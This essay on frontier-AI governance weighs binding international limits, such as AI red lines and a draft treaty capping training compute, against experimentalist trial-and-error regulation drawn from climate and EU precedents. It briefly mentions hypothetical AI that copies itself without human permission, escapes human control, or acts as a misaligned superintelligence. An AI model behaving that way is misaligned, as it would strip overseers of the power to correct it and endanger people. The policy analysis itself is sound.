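# Fixed international targets or experimentalist governance for frontier AI: which should come first

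## What has to be decided, and in what order

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. A general-purpose model is a single trained program that can draft a contract, write software, answer a medical question and look for security flaws in a network. US companies make most of the leading models, but people use them, and can misuse them, nearly everywhere, so governments have begun to discuss joint rules. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl, calls the opportunities and the risks "inherently global".

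Proposals for joint rules on frontier AI differ over what should come first. Some would have states first agree on binding international limits with dates, and work out the technical detail later. Others would have regulators and developers first try out rules area by area, compare the results, and later bind everyone to the rules that worked. Political theorists call this second approach experimentalist governance. In its full form, it is a cycle in which broad goals guide local trials, peers compare the results, and the participants then revise both the goals and the rules.

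### One limit, before or after the test

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced that it had trained a model called Mythos and would not make it generally available because its hacking abilities had advanced so sharply. The Foundation for American Innovation's *No to Laissez-Faire on AI, Yes to a Light Touch* (2026) reports the company's claim that Mythos could disable software on which power plants, banks and armed forces rely. States that do not want to depend on each company making the same choice could agree today that from 1 January 2029 nobody may release a model able to break into a well-defended network without human help. Or they could wait to agree on a limit until regulators know how to test for that ability.

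The test is harder to write than the limit, because two governments could sign the same sentence about "well-defended networks" and mean very different things by it. Somebody has to choose the network, how well to defend it, which tools and how much computing time to give the model, whether the company's own safeguards stay on, and what success rate to allow. A rule that tolerated anything under 10% would allow a model that breaks in on 2% of its attempts, but an attacker can try more than once. If the attempts are independent, fifty of them give a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%, of at least one success.

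People who want the limit first know this but don't see it as a serious obstacle. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, a post on LessWrong, lists how to measure dangerous capabilities and where to draw the line among the questions still open. It argues that states don't need final answers to either before they negotiate, or even before they sign, because many treaties include ways to update their rules. Charles Sabel and David Victor, who made the experimentalist case for climate policy in Boston Review in 2020, would reverse this order, making binding global commitments the outcome of the work rather than its starting point.

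Diplomacy has so far been vague on this point. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that would convene states when models cross capability thresholds (measured levels of ability at which a duty or prohibition takes effect). Governments would still have to negotiate what those thresholds are, as the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

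### Four choices, often mistaken for one

Someone who accepts the timing of the 2029 limit may still object to its legal force, to the involvement of foreign governments, or to a number that nobody can change afterwards, and each of these is a separate objection.

One decision is whether targets should be legally binding. A target is a limit or outcome that someone has undertaken to meet, and a timetable sets the dates for meeting it or each step towards it. A binding target here means one that an international agreement legally obliges states to meet. A voluntary target may have the same number and date, but missing it breaks no law. The safety commitments that leading developers made at the AI summit in Seoul were voluntary, according to Lawfare.

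A rule's legal force is separate from its international reach, and a national statute can bind a company far more tightly than a declaration by twenty heads of government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sketches a route that starts with national law. Countries tie their own rules to the amount of computing that goes into a model, with measures such as risk assessments, prior approvals and reports on data-centre use. An international agency, modelled on the one for atomic energy, could then harmonise and monitor the national regimes, and a non-proliferation agreement on advanced chips could support this. On this route, rules have legal force from the first national law and gain international reach later.

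States must also decide whether an agreement should include a procedure for changing its own limits. Loosening limits is more awkward than tightening them, because companies and governments that find a limit burdensome will always have reasons to say that the danger has passed. An otherwise strict agreement can fail to specify when its limits may be relaxed, and Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that it remains unclear which conditions should decide this.

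The remaining decision is what a limit should come before. It could come before a reliable test, before any serious accident, or before models reach some level of ability. The Institute for Law & AI contrasts participants such as OpenAI, which said in 2023 that binding international rules might become necessary once systems reach a certain capability, with The Elders, a group of former politicians who wanted a treaty at once. These positions are closer than they look, since states could sign a rule today that takes effect only when a model crosses a threshold. States could also use a framework convention, which Villalobos and Maas (2024) examine in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. They would bind themselves to general duties first and write the specific obligations into later protocols.

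The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, initially required members to halve their use of the most common ones by 1998. The target was legally binding, but the parties could revise it. They reassess their measures every few years, and according to Sabel and Victor in Boston Review, they relaxed goals through exemptions and longer deadlines when a problem proved unexpectedly hard.

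The opposite combination appeared in Paris in November 2026, when ten AI companies signed a declaration promising shutdown mechanisms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. A model either has a working off switch or it doesn't, so the substance of that promise doesn't change as testers learn more about the model's abilities. Only the companies' word binds them to the pledge, so they could abandon it, but that freedom is different from an agreed procedure for changing it.

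Four choices with two options each give sixteen possible arrangements. Public debate is usually between just two of them: a binding, fixed international limit agreed now, and voluntary, adjustable national rules that might become binding later. Someone who dislikes both can consider the other fourteen, though some are odd combinations.

### Goals and sectors

Experimentalists start from a framework goal, a broad and provisional aim that directs local trials without prescribing the means. An example would be "AI should not make hospitals easier to attack." Regulators in Singapore and Brussels could both run trials toward that goal while trying different remedies. A framework goal differs from a target in that nobody can yet say whether it has been met. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, gives concern for safety and for innovation as examples of framework goals that jurisdictions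 already share in regulating AI.

The trials proceed by sector. Sector-level rulemaking means writing separate rules for each area of use or risk, and with AI the distinction matters because it largely determines who has to follow the rules. An area of use is a field in which people apply models, such as medicine or finance. Existing regulators know these fields, and their rules fall mostly on the hospital or the bank. An area of risk is a kind of harm, such as cyber attacks, biological weapons, or the dangers of automated AI research, in which models build their successors. Rules for these risks fall mostly on the developer, because the model has the relevant ability before any hospital or bank buys it.

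AI is harder to divide into sectors than the ozone treaty's subject was. The treaty's sectors, such as solvents, foams and refrigerants, each had their own technologies and experts, whereas the same AI model may summarise a patient's notes and search a bank's software for flaws. A medical regulator who approves the first use has no say over the second. A cyber regulator who makes the developer suppress the model's skill at finding flaws also takes a tool from the bank's security staff, who need it to find and repair those flaws before a thief exploits them. Because general-purpose models cut across areas of use and risk, two committees working carefully in their own sectors can issue conflicting instructions about the same model.

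Sectoral agreements can also be binding and international. A 2024 climate commentary in the Taipei Times urges governments to focus on narrow agreements for crucial industries, modeled on the Montreal Protocol and the convention on pollution from ships, which are both binding treaties. A treaty covering only AI and cyber attacks would be sectoral in the same sense. *What exactly would an international AI treaty say*, published on LessWrong, divides the issues differently, arguing that countries should regulate particular misuses of AI, some of them internationally, but should not delay a treaty against global catastrophe to do so.

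### What a target can fix

Negotiators who do settle on a target still have to say what it is a target for. There are four candidates.

A target can limit an input, usually training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a standard model, a common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of adjustable values in the model and by the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with a trillion such values and a text of 15 trillion fragments takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts, so an inspector can apply the limit before the model exists. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that would require audits of models above a compute threshold. But compute is only a proxy for risk. A small model trained intensively on breaking into computer systems could stay under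 the threshold while a huge, harmless one exceeds it. The Institute for Law & AI uses the term "governance misspecification" for rules whose proxy stops working as intended, and discusses both compute thresholds and the term "frontier AI" in those terms.

A target can instead limit a capability, as the 2029 limit does. This is closer to what people worry about, but it depends entirely on the test used to measure the capability. In a forum post that applies climate lessons to AI, Schwab wants governments to make specific capability benchmarks legally binding, but concedes that setting them has been difficult because the systems change so fast.

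Outcome targets, which limit the harm itself or its probability, are the closest to what people care about. States might agree, for example, to keep the yearly chance of a major AI-enabled blackout below one in a thousand. But a government could hardly tell from a decade without a blackout whether it was meeting the target or missing it by a factor of ten. Such a decade would be 99% likely if the true yearly chance were one in a thousand, and still about 90% likely if it were ten times higher.

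The remaining option is to require a procedure, such as the testing before release that the 22 leaders asked of companies in September. This is the easiest of the four options to adopt early, because states can require it without agreeing on what a dangerous result looks like. It also restrains companies the least, because a company could find in testing that its model can break into secure computer systems and still release it, unless another rule specifies what must follow a bad result. Crum describes the European Union's 2024 AI Act as still "very procedural" and takes this as a sign of an incremental and open-ended approach.

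Which should come first therefore depends on the kind of target. Negotiators can set a limit before the test exists with little difficulty if they want to fix a procedure. Fixing a capability this way is much harder, because nobody can say what they have agreed to until there is a test.

### An argument borrowed from climate policy

Most of the direct argument about order concerns greenhouse gases. According to Sabel and Victor, climate diplomats assumed that no country would cut emissions unless a single binding global agreement covered them all. Experimentalists disagreed. Their critics in the Boston Review forum mostly made a different claim about what must come first. The political scientist Jessica Green argued that governments had to deal with the conflicts between winners and losers before experiments could achieve much, and Sabel and Victor answered that problem-solving need not wait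 for a political settlement. Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, welcomed their case against the Paris climate agreement but thought it wrong to set experiments against global agreement at all. So the climate debate, though the fullest on this question, gives only partial guidance on whether to set a dated limit before experiments begin.

On AI, the two camps mostly don't address each other's arguments. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that states halt dangerous advances in capability until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. Experimentalist writing on AI argues against a different position. Crum weighs the theory against the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU product rules to become the world's rules, and *MARLA* (2026), a scheme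 for regulatory learning under the EU AI Act, also draws on experimentalist literature. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, does reject treaties made in advance, but because of the great powers' political incentives and the slowness of diplomacy. He expects international rules to come out of crises, rather than from the patient comparison of local trials that experimentalists favor.

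Advocates of treaty limits and experimentalists do not appear to have answered each other in print on frontier AI. Both use the same climate examples but draw contrary lessons from them. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change* recommends approaching AI with the attitude of the first UN climate conference, where countries pushed for binding commitments years before there was strong scientific consensus. Schwab credits the ozone treaty's success to scientists who gave policymakers specific, measurable indicators. In Sabel and Victor's account, the treaty's founders had not even agreed that a 50% cut was the right goal.

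## The case for binding international targets first

People who want binding international limits first think governments should agree on them early because nobody knows where the danger begins. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French Center for AI Safety, launched a campaign for such limits in September 2025, saying he wanted to prevent irreversible harm. HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quotes him as saying that even if nations cannot agree on what to do with AI, "they must at least agree on what AI must never do."

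Segerie's campaign calls on governments to sign an agreement prohibiting certain behaviours and uses of AI. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would cap training compute.

### Red lines by the end of 2026

A red line is an AI behaviour or use that an agreement would prohibit outright. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urges governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it at the launch, and more than 300 have now signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award.

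The organisers offer examples but endorse no particular line, leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Some examples concern what people do with AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons, while others concern what a system can do, such as copying itself without human permission. One would prohibit the uncontrolled release of models that find and exploit unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". Negotiators would still have to say whose patching they meant, since a large bank may repair a flaw in days and a small hospital may take months.

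The organisers' suggested steps are more modest than their headline demand. Under their plan, by the end of 2026 states would only have begun a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of willing countries would have launched talks on a treaty. Even that looks unlikely, because on 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking states to "begin discussions" on a framework for managing AI risk, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted them to finish the framework within a year. The next day he asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate its risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) does not indicate that he put either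 first.

Diplomats have spent years discussing one of the campaign's examples, a ban on weapons that kill without meaningful human control. Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. States instead agreed to continue talks until 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

### A ceiling on training

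The MIRI draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose superhuman abilities would be enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft moratorium, took a similar approach and borrowed from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

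Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before someone trains it, so their draft limits computing power instead. It measures chips in units of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI processor.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10²³ FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned |
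| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Advance report, and written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training below 10²² FLOP | No approval or oversight |
| Holding linked chips with more power than 16 H100s | Only in declared, monitored facilities |

The trillion-value model described earlier, at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, would exceed the ceiling by a factor of 90. In mid-2025, Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 existing models that also exceeded it. Their draft would let people keep using these models while restricting further training.

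States would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find all the larger chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of them. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure a facility's power use, or rerun part of its declared work to check that the results match. If inspectors could not establish what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips, because such research could let models improve without exceeding the ceiling.

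The chip limit supports the main ceiling well. On the draft's assumptions, sixteen H100s, the most that anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But by the same arithmetic, someone could use those unregistered chips to exceed the 10²³ limit on retraining older models after 73 days.

Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses that need further study, and they admit that the political will for the agreement does not exist. They also describe a staged route that would start with transparency and confidence-building, so even they don't expect governments to begin by agreeing to this ceiling.

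### What each proposal would catch

The two proposals would treat some models in opposite ways. A red line against self-replication would prohibit a model that copies itself onto other people's servers. If a company trained that model with 5 × 10²³ operations, the MIRI draft would not prohibit it automatically, although an inspector could refuse to approve the training. The draft would ban a model that only predicts protein shapes if a laboratory trained it with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, unless the agreement's technical body granted an exemption. None of the campaign's examples would cover that model.

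An inspector can apply the ceiling without testing the finished model, but enforcing a red line against self-replication usually requires testing it, and two testers may disagree. Governments that signed the red line would therefore still need someone to develop the test. Regulators could do much of that work through local trials.

### Rivals who won't stop alone

In February 2026 only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed its non-binding pledge, and neither the US nor China was among them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", as Asia Financial's *China, US Opt Out of Global Pledge on AI Use* reports. They wanted responsible restrictions but did not want to limit themselves while their adversaries went ahead. Advocates of a binding limit apply the same reasoning to frontier AI:

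1. A developer or state that holds back alone loses ground to its rivals.
2. Each would rather accept the danger of pushing ahead than lose that ground.
3. All of them would be better off if everyone held back than if everyone pushed ahead.
4. Only a limit that binds everyone can make holding back the better choice for each.

Therefore states should agree on such a limit before they expect anyone to hold back.

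Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that the US could pause alone for about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They think a joint pause by the US and China, without worldwide enforcement, would probably last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

Whether a binding limit would change the rivals' behaviour depends on how they weigh the lead against the danger. In the table below, a rival that pushes ahead alone gains a lead worth 5, and the other loses 5. If either pushes ahead, both also suffer an expected loss from the danger, 2 in one column and 8 in the other. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

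| What the rivals do | Danger costs each side 2 | Danger costs each side 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | A: 0, B: 0 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Only A pushes ahead | A: +3, B: −7 | A: −3, B: −13 |
| Only B pushes ahead | A: −7, B: +3 | A: −13, B: −3 |
| Both push ahead | A: −2, B: −2 | A: −8, B: −8 |

When the danger lowers each side's payoff by 2, A does better by pushing ahead whatever B does. A gets 3 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −2 instead of −7 if B doesn't. B is in the same position, so both push ahead and end up with −2, when they could have had 0 by both holding back.

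A treaty changes these numbers only if it penalizes cheating. Suppose the penalty is 10 and inspectors catch one cheat in five. The expected penalty is then 2, and A still gains by pushing ahead alone. If inspectors catch two in five, the expected penalty is 4, and A prefers to hold back as long as it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Once the expected penalty exceeds 5, A should hold back regardless of what it expects B to do.

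When the loss from the danger is 8, neither side wants to push ahead alone, but each still wants to push ahead if the other does, because falling behind would add to a danger it already faces. A needs no threat of punishment to hold back. It should do so if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above 62.5%. Inspections could give A that confidence, but if the rivals already trust each other that much, the treaty doesn't change what they do.

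Both columns follow one rule. Write *L* for the value of the lead, *D* for the cost of the danger, *q* for the chance that the other side holds back, and *P* for the expected penalty. A rival does better by holding back when

*q* × *D* + *P* > *L*.

The danger is multiplied by *q* because holding back averts it only if the other side holds back too. This is also why advocates want to bind everyone. If A had ten rivals, each 95% likely to comply, the chance that all ten complied would be about 60%, just below the 62.5% needed in the second column if the same rule applied to a larger group.

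The table also shows a tension in the advocates' case. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) argues that superintelligence differs from nuclear weapons because a misaligned one, with goals its makers did not intend, would kill its owner too. Governments that believed this would no longer want to push ahead whatever others did, and would mainly need proof that their rivals had stopped. The collective-action argument is therefore strongest when leaders think the danger is real but smaller than the potential gain. According to the paper, neither the US nor China was concerned enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. A treaty signed under those conditions would have to rely on penalties, and it is far from clear that states would accept them.

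Developers sometimes hold back without a treaty. Anthropic, for example, decided against making Mythos generally available. But it had already trained the model, and the MIRI draft is mainly concerned with training.

### Errors that leave nobody to correct them

Another argument for early limits does not depend on rivalry at all. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, writes there that "we may not get a chance to learn from our mistakes." Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so it would be wise to brake now. Written out, the reasoning is:

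1. Trial and error works only if people survive the error with enough power to correct it.
2. Some failures of frontier AI, above all a permanent loss of human control, would take that power away.
3. Nobody can tell in advance which model would cause such a failure.

Therefore, for failures of this kind, the limit must come before the trial.

This is the advocates' best argument, and an experimentalist could fully accept it for the failures it describes. It does not apply to a model that helps thieves rob a bank, because the regulators will still be there afterwards to write a better rule. It also does not show that the limit must be international. A country that feared losing control of its own models would have reason to stop building them whatever other countries did, although stopping would not protect it from models built elsewhere.

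The case for binding targets first depends heavily on how likely a permanent failure is. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at around 10%, and they argue that no government would accept such odds in any other field. Someone who put the chance at one in a million would worry more about the medicines and scientific discoveries that a halt might delay. The case would also be weaker if small failures reliably came before large ones, because regulators could then learn from the small ones in time to prevent the large ones. Scher and colleagues reply that the field has no reliable way to predict when dangerous capabilities will appear.

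The draft still allows learning. Inspectors could follow improvements in training methods by monitoring permitted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. The trials would continue on models the drafters expect to be safe.

Scher and colleagues also argue that waiting makes a halt harder to enforce. Until someone trains a dangerous model, inspectors can concentrate on training. Afterwards they must also monitor how people run it, which is more intrusive. In August 2025 the drafters thought it was not obvious that running existing models could substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Eight months later Anthropic was withholding Mythos because of its hacking abilities. If running a model like that could cause a catastrophe, controls on training alone are already too late by the drafters' own reasoning.

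### Rules that drift towards industry

Advocates of early limits also fear that local rules will weaken over time. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* says that a treaty would prevent a "race to the bottom" in which companies evade regulation by moving to less strict jurisdictions. The fuller argument runs like this:

1. Companies can move, or threaten to move, to places with weaker rules.
2. Regulators want the companies' investment and rely on them for information about their models.
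3. A regulator acting alone will therefore tend to settle for rules that the companies accept.
4. An international limit takes the choice to go below it out of the regulator's hands.

Therefore states should agree on the limit before they leave the details to local regulators.

The campaign describes relocation only as a risk and gives no case of an AI company that moved to escape a rule. A company can also move its offices more easily than its customers. The Brussels effect mentioned earlier depends on companies following EU rules because they want to sell there, so a large market can raise standards as well as lower them.

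It is also unclear why an international limit would escape the same pressure. The campaign describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree" and says that the leading companies have already begun to apply such lines in their own safety frameworks. If diplomats started from those frameworks, they might agree on a limit that every large developer was already comfortable with. Such a limit would still be useful because it would stop the rules from weakening further, but it would not constrain anyone at first.

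### A date to build towards

The remaining argument is that a binding target would speed up the work needed to enforce it:

1. Strict verification needs tools that nobody has yet perfected, such as chips that can securely report what their owners use them for.
2. Companies and governments will invest more in these tools if they know what they will have to prove, and by when.
3. A binding target with a timetable tells them.

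Therefore states should set the target before the tools are ready.

The slow development of such chips is consistent with this. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by Aarne and colleagues that chip mechanisms able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years to develop. More than a year after that estimate, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress. This could be because nobody had a strong reason to build the mechanisms, or because they are hard to build.

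The MIRI draft would create a stronger incentive than a set date would. A factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips until they could, so its owner would have a strong reason to help them. But the draft's deadlines are too short for states to wait for better chips. States would have 120 days to register their clusters, and human inspectors would have to do much of the checking until better chips were available.

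The campaign's end-of-2026 deadline is a poor test of this argument. The campaign asked diplomats to reach an agreement but gave engineers nothing specific to build, and no government or company will face a penalty if the deadline is missed.

### Whether a wrong limit can be relaxed

One objection is that a number chosen early will probably be wrong. Scher and colleagues expect this. They say nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and a ceiling set too high could end in catastrophe, so they would start low and let the agreement's members adjust the number later.

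The ceiling could be hard to adjust under the draft's rules. The technical body proposes changes, but it answers to an executive council, initially made up of the US and China, and either country can veto a proposal. If the ceiling turned out to be ten times too low and American companies stood to gain most from raising it, China could refuse or demand something unrelated in return. Either country could also veto exemptions for particular uses, such as medical technology.

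Members might also struggle to find out that the ceiling was too low. While it held, nobody could lawfully train a more powerful model without an exemption, so there would be little direct evidence about whether such models were safe. The case for raising the ceiling would have to rest largely on older models, smaller training runs and research into controlling AI. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, including a record of solving problems in that research over several years, but they leave the exact terms open. A ceiling that was too low could therefore stay in place for a long time. The drafters can still say that this is the better mistake, but they are then relying on the danger of irreversible harm and no longer on the promise that members can relax the ceiling later.

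Advocates of strict limits should worry more that the same veto applies to lowering the ceiling. Because training methods improve, the same number of operations will tend to produce more capable models over time, even if the restrictions on research slow this down. In an emergency the head of the technical body can lower the ceiling at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it, so one member could block a permanent reduction. Scheduled reductions that took effect unless both members agreed to stop them would avoid this problem, but the draft's article on training includes none.

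## The case for trial and error first

The ceiling on training compute is based on numbers that its drafters call guesses. Experimentalists think negotiators who have to guess should wait for the results of local trials before writing a binding global rule.

The idea began as a theory of American government. Dorf and Sabel (1998), in *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism*, argued that national life is too varied and changes too fast for Congress or the courts to settle most cases in advance. They proposed that agencies let local bodies and companies choose their own methods, provided they report the results, and then base standards on the best of those results. Dorf and Sabel thought this was already happening in fields as different as child protection and nuclear plant safety. Sabel and Zeitlin (2007), in *Learning from Difference*, described the same pattern in EU regulation. Charles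 Sabel, a law professor, and David Victor then applied the idea to climate change in their 2020 essay and a 2022 book.

### The cycle

The cycle begins with a thin consensus, in which participants agree that a problem must be tackled and on a first step, but not on the problem's size or solution. According to Sabel and Victor in Boston Review, the founders are simply those who want to act, and they bring in others as their expertise becomes relevant.

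The founders then hand the problem to the people who deal with it directly. In *Fixing the Climate*, an interview about the book of the same name, Barbera and Sabel (2023) discuss an example from Irish dairy farming, where nitrates and phosphorus run off fields into the water. Standard limits on the concentration of these chemicals turned out to be of little use because the damage depends more on a field's slope, subsoil and underlying rock. Farmers now work with soil experts and agricultural advisers to draw up a plan for each field.

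Next, people who do similar work elsewhere review the results. They know the work well enough to recognise a bad excuse. Each local group has to report on agreed measures and compare its results with those of groups that tried something else. A conventional inspector checks whether people followed the rule, but these reviewers also ask whether the rule was a good one.

The participants then revise the rules, and they can change the goal as well as the methods. In Ireland, they used lessons from individual farms to rewrite the general rules. Sabel and Zeitlin add that participants should revise the measures of success and the decision-making procedure, and should let in newcomers whose views have become indispensable. Any consensus is provisional, so the cycle has no natural end.

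### A threat that nobody wants carried out

Peer review is weak on its own because a company can ignore the reviewers' advice or show them only flattering results. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge both problems. Their main remedy is a penalty default, a harsh outcome that follows if the parties fail to agree or improve.

Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term in contract law in 1989. Suppose the law holds a seller who delivers a machine part late liable only for losses he could have foreseen. A buyer whose factory will stand idle without the part has a reason to warn him, and the two can agree on terms that reflect the risk. Even if most sellers would have agreed to wider liability, the rule is useful because it makes the buyer disclose the risk.

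Sabel compares a regulator with a family-court judge who threatens to divide a divorcing couple's property herself. Her division would be lawful but badly suited to both households, so the couple share the information they need to work out a better one. The threat can work even if the judge doesn't know the best division, as long as both spouses want to avoid hers.

A penalty default is for cases in which nobody yet knows what the rule should be, and the people who could help write it would rather keep quiet. This differs from the penalty in the earlier treaty example, where inspectors knew the rule and punished anyone who broke it.

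The EU used such threats in the Florence Forum, where energy regulators, ministries and power companies have met since 1998 to work out rules for a common electricity market. When talks stalled, the European Commission threatened to apply competition law, and it could also propose legislation. Neither competition law nor legislation would have produced the detailed rules the market needed, so all the participants preferred to reach a deal. Sabel and Zeitlin report that the pressure was especially effective in disputes over charges for sending electricity across borders.

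But somebody must be able to carry out the threat, as an American agency or the European Commission can. Sabel and Zeitlin (2012), in *Experimentalist Governance*, argue that the method is particularly well suited to international problems, where no sovereign can set common goals. Without a sovereign, however, there is also no obvious authority to put pressure on the parties. Under the ozone treaty, powerful governments applied that pressure by threatening trade sanctions.

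### Binding rules at the end

Sabel and Victor want binding global commitments to come last, but they do not oppose international cooperation. Annicchiarico, Baratta and colleagues note in *Fixing the Climate with Experimentalist Governance?* (2024) that Sabel and Victor assume in their 2022 book that no response to climate change will succeed without such cooperation.

Sabel and Victor object to starting with a treaty because, if every country has to agree, it can be no more ambitious than its least willing member will accept. Nobody knows what deep cuts in emissions will cost, and the industries that stand to lose are well organised, so prudent negotiators delay or promise only what their countries would have done anyway. Sabel and Victor wrote that emissions rose by two-thirds between 1990 and 2020.

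Trials are supposed to change what countries and companies will agree to. A steelmaker that gets a cleaner process to work shows governments what they can reasonably demand. It also has a reason to want a strict standard, which would keep out competitors that still use the old process. Once enough companies are in this position, governments can make the cleaner process compulsory. They would first help companies that fell behind, and exclude them from important markets only if they repeatedly failed to improve.

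This is almost the opposite of the prisoner's dilemma that worries advocates of early limits. They expect whoever holds back alone to fall behind, but in Sabel and Victor's account a company that moves early can gain an advantage, because it has something to sell and a say in the standard. Which account fits frontier AI depends on the kind of restraint. A developer that makes its model more reliable may win hospitals as customers, but one that decides not to build a dangerous model has no product to offer them. The steelmaker was looking for another way to make steel, but when the danger is the ability itself, as with a model that breaks into networks, there may be no other way to make the model that removes the danger.

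### California's car rules

California set up its Air Resources Board in the late 1960s to deal with the smog in Los Angeles. The board threatens carmakers with demanding standards, phased in over several years, that it thinks they can probably meet. It also offers to hold regular talks with the carmakers and to tighten or relax the standards as evidence accumulates.

The board doesn't know what carmakers can achieve, and they have good reason not to tell it. If they all keep quiet, none of them has to take an expensive risk on a new technology. According to Sabel, the threat changes this because each capable company fears that the board will base the standard on a rival's technology, so these companies hurry to talk to the board, and eventually to one another.

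Sabel and Victor credit the board and other state agencies with speeding up the development of the electric car. In their reply to critics in Boston Review, they write that most of the car industry opposed decarbonisation until about 2010, but that ten years later many companies were competing to make electric cars. Neither the essay nor the interview gives figures for the standards or the pollution they prevented. The case is therefore better evidence that a regulator can get companies to talk than that the method cleans the air faster than a fixed rule would.

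California's standards were also legally binding on carmakers, even though the board revised them repeatedly. Countries can therefore put trials before a global treaty and still have binding rules at home from the beginning.

### Good water by 2015

The EU's Water Framework Directive, adopted in 2000, replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s. It required member states to bring their waters to "good status" by 2015 but deliberately left open the methods and values for assessing that status.

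In May 2001 the heads of the national water authorities and the Commission created a forum that the directive had not mentioned. Its working groups drafted guidance on measuring water quality, drawing on what member states already did. A coordinating group reviewed their work, and the national water directors met twice a year to steer the process. Governments sent regular reports to the Commission, which compared their progress on scoreboards.

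The officials treated the guidance as provisional, and every two years they reviewed the forum itself. After one review they reorganised it to deal better with problems that involved several working groups. The Commission and member states could also turn guidance into binding law, as they did for national reporting. In this respect the directive followed the experimentalist order of trials first and obligations afterwards.

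But the EU had made the goal and its deadline binding before anyone had finished defining the goal. Sabel and Zeitlin use this directive to illustrate their method, and it looks much like the arrangement that advocates of early targets want. The difference is that the countries involved already had a common court and a Commission to report to.

The results of experimentalist governance are hard to judge. Sabel and Zeitlin said in 2007 that the evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of any of the new EU arrangements, and that they were describing how the designers intended the arrangements to work. In 2020, Sabel and Victor claimed "tangible progress" on farm pollution but did not say how much of Europe's water had reached good status by the deadline.

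Elsewhere it is sometimes unclear whether the cycle is running at all. The European Union Studies Association's *Extending Experimentalist Governance* reviews a set of studies of EU rules with effects abroad. Two contributors, including Zeitlin, called the EU's forestry scheme among the most clearly experimentalist of its external policies. A third found only some elements of the method in the EU's chemicals law, and a fourth wrote of "experimentalism as an empty shell." Sabel and Zeitlin's own examples include European financial supervision, which they presented in May 2007 as a case of regulating before a failure. The banking crisis began that summer. Comparing national practices did not prevent the failure, though this does not show that the method caused it.

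### Winners and losers

In *The Existential Politics of Climate Change*, Green objects that experimentalist governance "puts the cart before the horse." As Sabel and Victor summarise her argument, power comes from owning things. The owners of a coal plant will use their influence to block any reform that makes it worthless, and a thin consensus leaves that influence intact. Governments must therefore break the owners' veto first, through detailed legislation or, if necessary, by nationalising their companies. A regulator can experiment usefully only after winning that fight, and Green thinks California's regulator had won it.

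Champatsingh (2025) reports that her 2025 book, *Existential Politics*, blames governments for focusing on measuring, reporting and trading emissions while avoiding the question of whose assets will lose their value. She is not defending international targets, and in a November 2025 article in the University of Toronto's *Global Climate Policy Is Broken* (2025), she called the Paris agreement close to irrelevant.

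Sabel and Victor reply that interests are "plastic." People can't know what they stand to lose until they know what is feasible, and a factory that damages the climate today need not do so forever. They also deny that California had settled its conflict with the carmakers in advance. The two sides argued for decades, and the board kept revising its standards as opinions about what was feasible changed.

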